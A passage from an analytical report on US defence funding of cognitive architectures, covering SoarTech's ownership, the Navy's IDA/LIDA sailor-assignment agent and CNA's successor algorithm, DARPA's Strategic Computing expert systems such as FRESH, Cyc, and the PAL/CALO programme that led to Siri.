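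The project belongs on the second rung, despite its name. Its model is for studying people who use weapons, and could show that they need more time or fewer alarms. The project would reach the fourth rung, weapons or command use, if a decision aid based on the model advised a crew during a real engagement. There is no sign of that in the project's public record.

### SoarTech and its owners

Soar Technology, or SoarTech, was founded to move TacAir-Soar and its helicopter counterpart, RWA-Soar, from the universities into the armed forces. Its first transfer was to the Air Force site at Mesa. The company has since broadened its business, and Edwards (2023), in *Trive's Portfolio Company Forward Slope Buys AI Tech Provider SoarTech*, lists AI and machine-learning products for the Pentagon, including autonomous systems that analyse large amounts of data and speed up decisions. That description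 could cover anything from a prototype to a tool in a command centre. SoarTech as a whole therefore has no single place on the ladder, and knowing only the buyer and the product category is not enough to place its individual products.

SoarTech has also changed hands several times. Forward Slope, a defence software firm backed by the private equity company Trive Capital, bought it in August 2023. Washington Technology's *Forward Slope acquires AI software integrator* (2023) reported that SoarTech's managers would invest in the combined business and join its leadership. By May 2024 SoarTech was a wholly owned subsidiary of Accelint, which combined Forward Slope, SoarTech and three other companies. In 2026 Accelint and Vitesse Systems, a hardware maker, adopted the common name Lyntris (Lyntris, 2026).

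Lyntris listed on the New York Stock Exchange in August 2026. The company and some existing shareholders raised $297.5 million, less than they had hoped, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Defense contractor Lyntris, shareholders raise about US$298 million in downsized U.S. IPO* (2026). Before the sale, CNA's *Defense tech firm Lyntris targets $2.5 billion valuation in US IPO* reported that Trive held 69% of the company and planned to hand its stake to its own investors and give up control.

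Unless the group has since sold it, SoarTech is now a small part of a listed defence contractor. Stock-market rules require Lyntris to publish its accounts, but the accounts may contain little about SoarTech. CNA reports that Lyntris has more than 200 active defence programmes, none of which brings in over 7% of revenue.

### Sigma, Leabra and CLARION

ONR has also helped to fund three other architectures, Sigma, Leabra and CLARION. Judging by the 2020 survey, all three are basic research. Rosenbloom began Sigma to see whether a few general mechanisms could produce all the abilities of a mind. Leabra simulates networks of neurons to explain how the brain learns. CLARION models how skills that people can't put into words interact with knowledge that they can.

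### Where the architectures stand now

The research groups remain active and now work together more closely. Laird, Rosenbloom, ACT-R's Christian Lebiere and the neuroscientist Andrea Stocco are working on a "Common Model of Cognition", a description of the mind that their separate architectures can share. Their latest paper, due to appear in the proceedings of the 2026 conference on artificial general intelligence, adds metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking, to the model.

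Much of the recent work on Soar involves language models. In an approach that James Kirk, Robert Wray, Peter Lindes and Laird described in 2024, a Soar agent asks a language model how to do an unfamiliar task. It collects several answers, checks them against what it knows about its surroundings and its own abilities, and repairs or rejects those that would not work. In 2025, Fang Yuan and colleagues instead used language models to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary English. If that becomes reliable, it could remove much of the labour that TacAir-Soar required.

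Language models already have the broad knowledge that programmers could never write into Soar by hand, so the architectures probably have most left to offer in memory, control and checking. Their explicit rules are also easier to inspect than a neural network. In a 2026 paper on the Soar list, Parth Ganeriwala and colleagues translate Soar models into the language of PRISM, a program that can calculate how likely a system is to reach a particular state. An engineer could use such a method to check an agent for dangerous behaviour before anyone relied on it.

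Anyone can download Soar, and it is now used well beyond the laboratories that US defence agencies fund. One paper from 2025 is about a Soar-based assistant for factory workers, and another is about how groups of drones interpret a mission.

ACT-R's supporters have been looking for a wider base. In August 2025 the civilian National Science Foundation began a one-year award of $299,138 to explore how ACT-R could become a self-sustaining open-source project, with users in robotics, the social sciences and system design as well as psychology. The money was for interviews and workshops, not research on the architecture. According to the award's description, the way ACT-R's development and user support are now funded "fundamentally limits its reach".

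The description does not mention defence money, so it is weak evidence that anyone wants to get away from the military. It does suggest that decades of grants had not given ACT-R a secure source of support. Defence agencies also helped pay for the field's meetings. ONR sponsored the International Conference on Cognitive Modeling in six different years between 2001 and 2017, more often than any other organisation on the conference's list of past sponsors. Even the civilian award lists better human-machine teaming, the stated purpose of ONR's programme, among its expected benefits.

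## IDA and LIDA, the Navy's experiment in assigning sailors by machine

IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent, was a program for assigning US Navy sailors to their next jobs. Stan Franklin and his group at the University of Memphis built it with Navy money between about 1998 and 2003. Its successor, LIDA, is one of the nine projects that the 2020 survey counted as having military ties. Unlike ACT-R and Soar, which began as general designs that researchers later applied to military tasks, IDA had a single naval task from the start. Franklin still gave it a design for a whole mind, including a mechanism from a theory of consciousness, so it is a good case for asking whether a navy needs such a general system.

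### The detailer's job

Sailors regularly finish a tour of duty in one post and move to another. Navy employees called detailers match them with jobs to be filled, called billets. There were about 280 detailers in 2003, according to Franklin's *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work*. Between one and four detailers served each "community" of sailors with similar jobs and pay grades, usually 500 to 2,500 people.

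A civilian employer can offer higher wages for a job that nobody wants. *Utility of Computer Model for Detailing* (Penrod, 2004) points out that Navy pay does not vary with the job in this way, so detailers have to balance supply and demand by other means. They must find someone with the right training, follow about sixty policies, keep moving costs down, get the sailor there on time and, if possible, offer a job the sailor will like. Sailors argue their case by phone, by email or in person. If a sailor and a detailer can't agree, the detailer assigns the sailor anyway, although the Navy tries to minimize such cases.

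Penrod, then a Navy lieutenant, put a typical batch at 45 sailors and 60 billets. In *Agent-Based Simulation System*, another thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, Ng studied whether software agents could help assign sailors. The thesis gives the total as more than 100,000 assignments a year, mostly made by hand.

*IDA, a Software Agent Cognitive System* (Franklin, 2003) explains that Franklin's group aimed both to automate the assignment of sailors and to model human cognition. It credits the US Navy with five years of support but does not give the amount or name the office that paid.

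### Global workspace theory

The overall design came from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. In this theory, a mind consists mainly of many small, specialised processes that work unconsciously and seldom communicate. Some of them form coalitions, which compete for a workspace that can hold very little at once. Information becomes conscious when the coalition carrying it wins and the workspace broadcasts it to all the other processes. Any process that can help then joins in.

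A cook is chopping onions and chatting to a friend when she smells burning. The smell wins the competition for her attention, and the broadcast reaches the processes that can put down the knife, break off the conversation and remember what is in the oven. None of these processes needed information in advance about which others would be useful. In Baars's theory, the function of consciousness is therefore to bring the right resources to bear on a new problem that habit can't solve.

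Franklin implemented the small processes as short pieces of code called codelets. But assigning sailors is largely routine, and a simpler program without a workspace could have done much of what IDA used its workspace for.

### From the sailor's email to a list of jobs

IDA served the Navy's community of aircraft technicians. A technician on shore duty in Norfolk, Virginia, might write to ask for reassignment to San Diego, giving her name, social security number and pay grade.

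Sailors sent detailers only a few dozen kinds of message, so IDA could process them without being able to understand English in general. Some codelets looked for surface features, such as a number formatted like a social security number or the name of a port. IDA then matched these features to templates. If the template for a reassignment request fit well enough, IDA recorded the request, the sailor's details and her preference in working memory.

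Each new item in working memory also prompts a search of long-term memory for earlier, associated items. The search works by content instead of by address, so a partial clue can be enough. If the technician has written before, this search could retrieve the earlier exchange.

Meanwhile, attention codelets monitor working memory, each for one kind of situation. One might respond to a social security number that has no personnel record beside it. It gathers the codelets carrying the relevant details into a coalition and raises its own activation, a number that determines how strongly it competes. If the coalition wins, IDA broadcasts its contents to every codelet in the program.

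The broadcast prompts some codelets to prepare a series of actions, in this case looking up the technician's record. IDA uses a "behaviour net" to choose among possible actions. Like a production rule, each action has conditions that must hold before it can run. It also has an activation, which comes from the program's built-in drives, the current situation and other actions linked to it. Among the actions whose conditions hold and whose activation exceeds a threshold, IDA runs the one with the highest activation. The drive to place the technician may strongly activate "offer a job", but that action can't run until there is a job to offer, so IDA looks up the record first.

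The same sequence of attention, broadcast and action then leads IDA to search the Navy's list of vacancies. IDA rules out any job that fails a hard constraint and produces a short list.

### Scoring three billets

IDA next gives each job on the short list a fitness score. For every issue or policy, a function measures how well the job suits the sailor in that respect, and a weight sets the issue's importance. The score is the weighted sum:

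$$F=\sum_i w_i f_i$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the job's suitability on issue *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight. Franklin's examples of issues include moving costs and the policy that sea duty should follow shore duty. The numbers below are illustrative, and suitability ranges from 0 to 1. The third job requires a higher pay grade than the technician has, and pay grade is a hard constraint in this example.

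| Issue | Weight | Ship in San Diego | Ship in Norfolk | Ship in San Diego, higher pay grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor's preference | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Moving cost | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Sea duty after shore duty | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Urgency of the vacancy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.74 | 0.62 | (0.84) |

The third job would have had the highest score, but the search has already excluded it for having the wrong pay grade, which a preference for San Diego cannot override. Of the remaining jobs, the first scores highest, at 0.74. If the Navy were short of money and swapped the weights on preference and moving cost, San Diego would fall to 0.58 and Norfolk would rise to 0.80. Whoever chooses the weights is therefore setting personnel policy.

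That was a problem, because detailers don't work from a list of weights. In *Learning High Quality Decisions with Neural Networks in "Conscious" Software Agents*, Kelemen, Franklin and Liang describe detailers' decisions as subjective and indeterminate, which makes standard optimisation methods hard to apply. They tried several techniques for learning the decisions, including neural networks and support vector machines, which learn a boundary between two classes such as acceptable and unacceptable matches. They reported "highly accurate classification and encouraging prediction". But a program that learns from detailers' past choices will also learn any bad habits they have.

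IDA computed the weighted sum in steps. According to Franklin, each function's value had to go through the competition for attention and the broadcast before the program wrote the next one into working memory. This may be a reasonable model of a person thinking through a decision, but it is a very roundabout way to add a few numbers. It may help explain why IDA needed the most powerful processor generally available and nearly as much memory as a workstation could hold.

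### Dates, proposals and objections

IDA also checks whether the technician can arrive at the right time. Starting with the highest-scoring job, it builds a scenario in which she leaves her post, takes leave, perhaps attends a course, travels and reports for duty. Suppose she leaves on 1 March, followed by a month of leave and a month of training, and the ship wants someone to arrive between June and August. She would arrive in May, one month too early, so the "gap" is one. IDA then tests a departure on 1 April, which reduces the gap to zero. If several dates fail, the program may move on to another job.

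IDA chose which job to offer using an idea from the nineteenth-century psychologist William James, who suggested that people act on any idea that comes to mind unless an opposing idea stops them. Several codelets with different priorities could propose jobs. One that gave most weight to moving costs might propose Norfolk, and another that gave more weight to the sailor's wishes might object and propose San Diego. A timekeeper codelet marked a proposal as the one to offer only if it stood for a certain time without an objection or a rival proposal.

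This could go on forever, so Franklin built in safeguards. Each time a codelet repeats a proposal, it has less activation and so is less likely to win the competition for attention. The timekeeper also shortens the time a proposal must survive. Eventually one proposal survives, and IDA writes an email offering that job to the technician.

A sailor can decline the job IDA offers, ask for another or ask to wait for the next list of vacancies. Franklin's sample negotiation takes a couple of months and about a dozen messages. The sailor asks for a job at the El Toro Marine base, and IDA refuses because he is due for sea duty. He waits for the next list and accepts a job on a ship based in San Diego. The El Toro exchange depends on a policy, a personnel record and an earlier message. A weighted sum cannot handle that kind of exchange, and it is where a broader architecture had the most to contribute.

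### How well did it work?

In early 2003 Franklin wrote that IDA could do everything a human detailer did except write the final orders. But no sailor looking for a job had used it. In the tests he describes, human detailers played the part of sailors and corresponded with the program.

The detailers also watched IDA at work. Franklin writes that they typically nodded and said, "Yes, that's how I do it." He says the tests satisfied them but doesn't give the number of detailers, the number of cases or an error rate. He also reports no trial comparing IDA's results with detailers' on the same cases.

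The detailers' nods are better evidence for the project's second aim than for its first. If detailers recognise their own reasoning in the program, it may be a fair model of how they think, or at least how they believe they think. But they could recognise that reasoning just as easily in a program that makes poor assignments. It would have been fairly simple to test the quality of IDA's assignments by giving the same 45 sailors and 60 billets to the program and to several detailers, then asking other detailers to judge the resulting lists without knowing which was IDA's.

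The nearest thing to such a comparison tested a different program. At the Naval Postgraduate School, Tan and Yeong's *Designing Economics Experiments to Demonstrate the Advantages of an Electronic Employment Market* had compared the existing system with two-sided matching, in which both sailors and commands (the ships and other units with vacancies) rank their options, and argued that matching would bring large benefits. Penrod then set up four experiments in which students acted as detailers and competed with a matching algorithm. He modeled artificial sailors and billets on a real community of aviation technicians and turned their preferences into numbers. A sailor who most wanted the south-west coast of the United States, for example, gave it a 5, the north-west coast a 4 and the east coast a 1.

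This was a cleaner design than the IDA tests, but students are not experienced detailers. The algorithm also had an advantage because Penrod judged success by the same kind of numbers that it used to make its matches. A real detailer might know things those numbers leave out, such as that a sailor's spouse has just found work in Norfolk.

IDA was an applied prototype, the second rung on the ladder of military connection. The original plan was to adapt it to each community and deploy it, but the Navy changed the plan two years into the project. No public evidence shows that any version later assigned a real sailor.

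### A separate agent for every sailor

The Navy now planned to give each sailor and each command a separate software agent, about 350,000 in all, instead of using one program that imitated a detailer.

A sailor would talk to his agent in a private chat room on the web. Between these conversations, the agent would negotiate on his behalf with the agents of various commands. If both the sailor and the command approved the deal, a broker agent would check it against Navy policy, and the sailor would receive his orders once the broker had approved it.

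Franklin admitted that if a system of hundreds of thousands of sophisticated agents seemed impossible, "that's because it is impossible." His solution was to build a separate system for each community of 500 to 5,000 sailors. The Navy would then have needed roughly 70 to 700 systems, and someone would have had to collect and encode a separate body of knowledge for each.

The redesign also changed whose interests the software was supposed to serve. IDA did a detailer's job, so it had to balance the sailor's wishes against the Navy's needs, whereas a sailor's agent was to be devoted to the sailor. The Navy would still pay for the agent, run it and write the policies that limited any deal, so a sailor might reasonably wonder how hard the agent would bargain. Franklin and his colleagues recognised that the autonomy of the agents and of the people involved was a major issue.

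By early 2003, after a year's work, the group had something it could demonstrate. *Computational efficiencies for multi-agents* (Liebowitz and Simien, 2005) describes a web-based multi-agent system for sailor assignment that was still under development at the Navy's personnel research laboratory. The system probably continued the same plan, though it may not have used much of IDA's technology. In a simulation, Ng found "potential advantages" in this kind of agent-based job market, but that does not show that one would work in the fleet.

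### Was IDA conscious?

Franklin called IDA a "conscious" software agent and usually kept the quotation marks. He meant that it implemented global workspace theory. His *"Conscious" Software Agents* asks whether IDA was sentient, that is, able to feel anything. It grants that IDA had no self, suggests that one could be added, and asks how anybody would support or deny the claim that IDA was truly conscious.

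If being conscious simply is having information broadcast in a global workspace, and IDA had such a broadcast, then IDA was conscious. But building what a theory describes does not make the theory true. Baars developed his theory to explain human minds. Even if broadcasting accompanies every conscious experience in people, consciousness may also require other features of a brain, in which case a program with the broadcast alone would feel nothing.

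The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes two senses of consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a system can use it for reasoning, report and control of action. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. IDA had a simple form of access, since a broadcast made a sailor's record available to the whole program. Concluding that IDA was phenomenally conscious would require an argument that access is enough, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

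Even if the theory is right, IDA may also have been too simple to be conscious. It sensed only strings of characters. According to Franklin, the running program could not yet solve novel problems, and Baars thinks the purpose of consciousness is to deal with novelty. Franklin thought IDA could be made to report its "experiences", but printing a sentence its programmers wrote would not be evidence that it felt anything.

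So there was very little reason to think that IDA was sentient. Its behaviour was no evidence of sentience, since other software can match sailors with jobs without any broadcast.

### How IDA became LIDA

Franklin's group wrote most of IDA's knowledge by hand. If sailors started sending a new kind of message, a programmer had to add a template for it. By 2005 the group had introduced LIDA, which added learning to the architecture (the extra L stands for "learning").

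LIDA has several kinds of learning. Perceptual learning lets an agent recognise new objects, categories and relations. Episodic learning records what happened, where and when. Procedural learning covers new actions and their expected results, and attentional learning adjusts what the agent notices. The broadcast drives them all, so an agent learns from whatever has just won the competition for attention. In principle, a LIDA-based detailer could notice that technicians with young children keep refusing a certain base, remember those refusals and stop offering it to them first, though no such detailer seems to exist.

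The change suited the research group's scientific aim better than the Navy's practical one. In 2003 several parts of the IDA model were still missing from the running program, including emotions in decision-making and a short-lived memory for recent events, though Franklin's other account from that year describes this memory as if it were already working. The Navy didn't need artificial emotions to fill billets, but the researchers needed them for a complete model of the mind. They could also develop the design further without sailors or Navy databases.

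Franklin had always thought of the technology as general. He expected it could automate the work of travel agents, loan officers, insurance agents and many others who talk to clients, consult databases and apply company rules. But, as with TacAir-Soar, each new job would have required a lot of extra knowledge. Franklin worried that the technology might send a customer an angry message, which he thought would matter more in civilian life than in the Navy.

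In 2008 the University of Memphis hosted the first international conference on artificial general intelligence. Researchers in the field came to treat LIDA as an AGI model, and some proposed using it for moral decisions, arguing that the mechanisms that handle ordinary choices could also handle ethical ones. Navy money had therefore helped start an AGI project, but the Navy did not get an AGI or, as far as the public record shows, a working system for assigning sailors.

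### The detailing marketplace

Human detailers were still making the final matches in June 2022, when *Navy Enlisted Detailing Marketplace Assignment Algorithm* (Sutton, Wilson and Townsley, 2022) described the process. Sutton, Wilson and Townsley worked for CNA, a non-profit research organisation that advises the Navy.

The assignment cycle took two months. Fleet commanders set priorities, and another office used these to rank the vacancies. Sailors then looked through the vacancies on a website and applied for up to seven. The commands ranked the applicants and added comments, and the detailers decided who got each job. A sailor could take part up to three times, starting about a year before his planned move. If he still had no job six months before the move, the Navy assigned him according to its own needs.

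Sailors did fairly well even without machine negotiators. CNA examined data on aviation structural mechanics from November 2016 to August 2021. When a sailor had applied and the detailer had not applied for him, he got one of his top two choices in 1,791 of 3,021 cases (59%). When a detailer had submitted an application, the sailor went to the detailer's choice in 415 of 507 cases (82%). But CNA could not match 19% of all orders to any application. Some of those sailors may have gone to jobs they had not asked for, in which case the figures overstate how well sailors did.

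The Navy was also introducing the Detailing Marketplace Assignment Policy, which aimed to fill more jobs at sea. Sailors would serve shorter tours and need new orders more often. A detailer already made about 100 assignments each cycle, and CNA expected that number to rise by 20 to 30%. The Navy office that placed enlisted sailors asked CNA for an algorithm to help.

### CNA's algorithm

CNA's method scores every possible pairing of a sailor and a job twice, once from the sailor's side and once from the command's. It uses data envelopment analysis, a technique for comparing options on several measures without fixing the weights in advance. An option gets the top score of 1 if no other option, or mixture of options, offers a better trade-off.

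CNA's simplest illustration compares assignments by moving cost and job priority, where a lower priority number means a more urgent vacancy. One assignment costs $2,650 and has a priority of 12.5. Another costs $4,300 but has a priority of 11.75. Both score 1, because the first is cheaper and the second is more urgent. A third assignment with a priority of 12.5 and a cost of $5,300 would score 0.5, because its cost would have to halve to match the first. The full version adds measures such as the sailor's ranking of the job, the command's ranking of the sailor, how well the sailor's training fits and how far the arrival date is from the one the command wants.

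The algorithm multiplies the two scores for each pairing and then finds the set of assignments with the highest total. IDA did not attempt this last step. Suppose a sailor called Diaz has combined scores of 0.9 for a carrier and 0.8 for an air station, while Cole has 0.8 for the carrier and 0.2 for the air station. A detailer who deals with Diaz first will send him to the carrier, which leaves Cole with the air station and gives a total of 1.1. An algorithm that considers them together sends Diaz to the air station and Cole to the carrier, for a total of 1.6.

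In 2022, detailers were still assigning sailors one at a time, which Sutton and colleagues identify as a source of inefficiency. IDA imitated detailers, so it copied the inefficiency. It could negotiate at length with Diaz and still give him the job that Cole needed. There are more than 10<sup>69</sup> ways to place 45 sailors in 60 billets, too many for any detailer, or a program that reasons like one, to compare. A standard assignment algorithm can quickly find the best set of assignments without checking them all.

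The assignment with the highest total score may not be the one everyone would choose. In CNA's worked example, with three sailors and three jobs, sailor 3 gives job 3 his highest score, and the command with job 3 gives sailor 3 its highest score. The algorithm nevertheless sends sailor 3 to job 1 and sailor 1 to job 3, because that raises the total to 2.352. In the two-sided matching that Penrod studied, this result would count as unstable, because sailor 3 and the command would both rather have each other and, in a free market, could make their own deal. The Navy can forbid that, but it may then have a disappointed sailor who thinks about leaving.

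CNA also suggested a way to guess preferences that sailors had not stated. If a sailor likes one job, the program looks for others that are close to it by Gower's distance. Each feature contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the distance is their average. Suppose two jobs require the same skill and are 300 miles apart, on a list where the largest distance between jobs is 6,000 miles. The skill contributes 0 and the location 0.05, so the average is 0.025 and the jobs are very similar. This is a crude substitute for asking the sailor, but it takes none of his time. The Navy already required sailors to fill in a "dreamsheet" of general preferences, which nobody used when assigning jobs. Some had asked for Germany, Brazil or France, where there were no vacancies.

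CNA's algorithm was another prototype in 2022. Its screens used fictitious data, and CNA wrote of what should happen "if the Navy adopts this algorithm". There was no more evidence that it improved results in the fleet than there had been for IDA. CNA wanted to help detailers, a more modest aim than Franklin's, which had been to replace them.

### What the Navy could do without

The Navy made much of IDA's architecture unnecessary by changing how sailors applied. When sailors wrote emails, a program had to interpret their requests. Once they could choose from a list on a website, their preferences arrived as numbers from 1 to 7. Pieces of information no longer had to compete for attention, because the software needed the same few facts about every sailor and was programmed to find them.

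The remaining problem was to compare many pairings fairly and quickly. A specialised method suited this better than a model of a human mind, which has a person's narrow attention as well as a person's flexibility. The specialised method was also easier to check, because an official can see why a pairing scored low and can compare the totals of two sets of assignments. IDA's choice, by contrast, depended partly on which objections its codelets happened to generate before time ran out.

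Some of the detailer's work does not fit into a table, however. CNA's algorithm does not use the comments that commands write about applicants, although these are "very influential to detailers". A command might explain that a technician with mediocre rankings once kept a squadron's aircraft flying through a difficult deployment. Somebody has to read the comment, decide how much it matters and perhaps write to a disappointed sailor. IDA's templates would have been poorly suited to reading such comments, but Franklin was right that reading them was part of the job.

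## DARPA's battle-management and cognitive-assistant programmes

The US Pacific Fleet was testing a program that matched ships with missions more than ten years before IDA, which was meant to match sailors with jobs. DARPA funded the fleet's program under Strategic Computing, which ran from 1983 to 1993. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes Strategic Computing as a billion-dollar initiative to advance "machine intelligence" by coordinating the development of chips, computers and software. In 2003 DARPA began a second broad attempt, called PAL, which contributed to a tool for Army commanders and to Siri, Apple's phone assistant.

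### How DARPA sold machine intelligence

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted the Strategic Computing programme to build a base of technology: faster chips, computers with many processors, and AI software for vision, speech, language and expert systems. An expert system is a program that applies facts and if-then rules gathered from human specialists. Kahn thought that research was unpredictable and that uses would emerge as it advanced, so he would not promise particular products. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that Congress would not pay for the programme on those terms. He insisted on military applications with deadlines, according to Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002).

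The plan therefore offered the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to advise aircrew, the Navy battle-management software, and the Army a self-driving vehicle. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* adds that the planners chose many of the technical targets to suit these applications. One target was a system that could understand 10,000 spoken words in an office, or 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit.

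### What FRESH did when a ship dropped out

The Navy's main part of the programme was the Fleet Command Center Battle Management Program at Pearl Harbor. DARPA and the Navy set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters and fed it the same data the headquarters received, but did not connect it to anything that could affect real operations. They planned five expert systems. The first was the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH), which Texas Instruments and a smaller company, BTG, built for about $10 million.

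Nicholas Sherwood, a Navy supply officer, studied FRESH to see whether the Atlantic Fleet could use it too. *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)* (Sherwood, 1988) includes test scenarios written by a Navy centre in San Diego. In one, the cruiser Worden is due to join a passage through the Sea of Japan in three days. The mission requires a working air-search radar, and the Worden reports that its radar has failed.

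FRESH compared each ship's reported readiness with a threshold that the fleet's staff had set, and raised an alert if the ship fell short. An officer could then build questions from a menu of English phrases. The officer might ask when the Worden's radar would be repaired and which other cruisers in Pearl Harbor carried the same radar, then whether the Halsey's was working, how much fuel she had, and what she was scheduled to do that week.

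The officer could also ask for a ranked list of replacements. For each ship, FRESH could list the operations the ship would miss and the time and fuel it would need to get there. It could also explain why it had ranked one ship above another. Sherwood thought this essential because no senior officer would follow a computer's advice without seeing the reasoning. Staff could test hypothetical changes without altering the real data.

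By 1987, according to Roland and Shiman, FRESH did in 90 minutes work that usually took the fleet's staff 15 hours. Sherwood, who visited Pearl Harbor, saw updates and decisions about damaged ships take minutes rather than the several hours they had once taken. These figures may refer to different tasks, but both are evidence that FRESH saved a lot of time. They are weaker evidence that it improved decisions. Sherwood did not set out to prove that FRESH was effective, and neither account describes a trial in which FRESH and the staff chose replacements for the same ships.

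The accounts also differ on how much the Navy used FRESH. Roland and Shiman write that by 1987 the Navy was using it "routinely" to monitor its ships in the Pacific. Sherwood wrote in March 1988 that its real-time operational uses were still "very limited". Both are probably right. The Navy mainly used FRESH to produce a daily list of low-readiness ships for staff meetings, which was routine use but little of what its designers had intended. Even that list had a basic flaw, since it showed that a ship had a problem but not what the problem was.

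FRESH's data caused more trouble than its reasoning. The database assumed that every ship in a class carried the same equipment as the first ship built. The Navy's parts centre estimated that, five years after construction of a new class began, the later ships shared at most half of the first ship's equipment. FRESH could therefore give an officer a logical explanation for sending a ship that lacked the right radar.

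Sherwood nevertheless recommended FRESH for the Atlantic Fleet, where staff still did this work by hand, and estimated that the changes would take at least nine months. It is unclear whether the transfer went ahead. Roland and Shiman judged in 2002 that battle management had succeeded and given the Navy two useful expert systems for planning and analysis. FRESH just about reaches the fourth rung of the ladder of military connection because it informed the decisions of a fleet's commanders, although most of its work was closer to dispatching taxis than to aiming weapons.

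### The general system that DARPA did not get

FRESH contained knowledge only about ships' schedules. Kahn had wanted much more, including a generic expert system, which would have built-in reasoning software and let people add knowledge of any subject. DARPA's contractors developed many of the parts, such as methods for reasoning with uncertain facts, but never managed to combine them in a single system that worked across subjects.

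The pilot's associate consisted of five expert systems, covering matters such as tactics and the state of the aircraft. When Lockheed's engineers combined them, each still had its own objective, and they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. In a 1988 demonstration the system took 180 minutes to do the computing for a 30-minute flight. Faster computers could have fixed that, but the software also could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would leave the aircraft. The project ended without a system that pilots could use in combat.

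The Army's driverless vehicle also fell short because computer vision did not improve fast enough, but speech recognition and language software met or exceeded their targets. DART, a logistics program added later, is said to have helped enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI, though Roland and Shiman report this claim without testing it. By the end, Strategic Computing had shifted its focus from machine intelligence to powerful parallel computers.

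In 1986 DARPA added "smart weapons" to the Strategic Computing programme. One was to be an unmanned aircraft that would attack targets deep in enemy territory. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of critics, had predicted that the Army's reconnaissance vehicle would become a similar weapon. Some officials did want to take the technology in that direction, but the programme never produced the autonomous weapons the group feared.

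### Cyc and common sense by hand

Doug Lenat began Cyc because he thought expert systems failed outside their specialities for lack of common sense. A medical program, for example, could diagnose a rusty car with a disease if someone typed in the car's symptoms. Cyc was meant to hold the ordinary knowledge that specialists never think to mention.

Defence agencies became important customers of Cycorp, Lenat's company. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, DARPA included Cycorp in programmes to build large stores of knowledge and let experts add to them without a programmer's help. Cycorp also had the terrorism contract that the 2020 survey counted as the company's military tie.

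Cyc could help an analyst who wanted to know which groups could attack a ship from under water. A database might record that one group bought breathing equipment and that two of its members trained as divers, but a search for "underwater attack" would find neither fact. Cyc could connect them if somebody had given it rules that such equipment lets a trained person stay under water and that a person under water can approach a ship unseen. The analyst could then inspect each step of its reasoning.

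However, people have to write those rules, and the system may miss an obvious conclusion if one is missing. The contract shows that the military saw a use for hand-written common-sense rules, but not that they helped analysts reach better conclusions. Cyc's terrorism work belongs on at least the second rung, and on the third if analysts relied on it in their jobs.

### An assistant that learns

PAL, the Personalized Assistant that Learns, took the opposite approach. DARPA called it the first broad research programme in cognitive systems since Strategic Computing, and hoped that software able to learn would not need constant reprogramming. PAL was part of a wider change at the agency, which had made cognitive computing one of eight "strategic thrusts" in its programme guide for fiscal 2003 and 2004.

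DARPA (2003) announced two projects. Carnegie Mellon University received $7 million for the first phase of RADAR, an assistant for busy managers that would sort email, plan meetings and allocate office space. SRI International received $22 million for the first phase of CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. CALO's name alludes to the Latin word for a soldier's servant. SRI's 20 subcontractors included Boeing's research division and many of the leading US computer science departments, among them the University of Michigan's, the home of Soar. SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the project's history, gives the full cost as $150 million over five years, with more than 300 researchers.

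DARPA's stated goal was to build systems that could reason, learn from experience, take advice, explain themselves and respond intelligently to new situations, which is close to the definition of AGI used here. The tasks were much more modest. MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007) describes CALO as an attempt to help computers understand their users' intentions, including by managing their information. An office was a sensible place to try this, because the work is varied, mistakes usually do little harm, and the researchers could test the software on themselves.

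The project's main requirement was "learning in the wild". AFCEA, an association of military communications and electronics professionals, says CALO had to learn from its surroundings without programmers intervening. Each year, after a user had worked with the system for some time, evaluators asked it 153 questions that an administrative assistant should be able to answer, mostly about that user's life. They compared the results with the previous year's and tried to work out how much of the score came from what CALO had learned for itself.

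Separating what CALO had learned from what programmers had written into it mattered because a team could otherwise have raised its score each year simply by writing more rules, which is how TacAir-Soar had become so good at flying. Suppose CALO correctly picks the colleague who should receive a budget report. This shows learning if CALO learned from old emails that the user always sends these reports to her deputy, but not if a programmer wrote a rule that they go to the head of finance. However, the test still measured CALO's knowledge of its user rather than whether the user got more done.

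DARPA also wanted PAL to reduce the large staffs that commanders need, so that command posts could be smaller, more mobile and harder to destroy. It refined the prototypes with military users, and parts of PAL went into the Army's Command Post of the Future, software that combines different data feeds on one display. This was the fourth rung, since commanders used the display to make decisions during operations. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* mentions voice-based interaction for military planning as one use of PAL.

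### From CALO to Siri

SRI spun off its virtual-assistant work as an independent company, Siri, in 2007, before PAL had finished. Adam Cheyer, who had helped lead the CALO work, was one of Siri's founders. Private investors funded the development of its product, an iPhone app released in early 2010. Apple bought the company that April and built Siri into the iPhone 4S the following year.

Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and other non-profit organisations can generally own what they invent with federal money, while the government keeps a licence to use it. DARPA could therefore put parts of PAL into an Army command post while SRI, a non-profit, sold related ideas to consumers.

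Siri drew most clearly on CALO's people and ambition. Cheyer and his colleagues had spent years working out how one assistant could interpret a request and coordinate separate programs to carry it out, and Siri did the same with services such as restaurant booking. It is less clear how much of CALO's code, if any, ended up on the iPhone. The speech recognition came from another company, Nuance, which by then owned Dragon Systems' dictation software. DARPA's speech research of the 1970s therefore also contributed to Siri, through a separate commercial route.

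Much of what made CALO interesting as research on general intelligence did not carry over to Siri. CALO was meant to learn about its user's projects and colleagues over months and pick up new tasks by watching. The Siri of 2011 mostly recognised the kinds of request its developers had prepared for, such as setting a reminder or checking the weather. This made commercial sense because a phone has to work for a new user on the first day. Siri did not keep CALO's military application either, and consumers used it for everyday tasks such as finding a restaurant.

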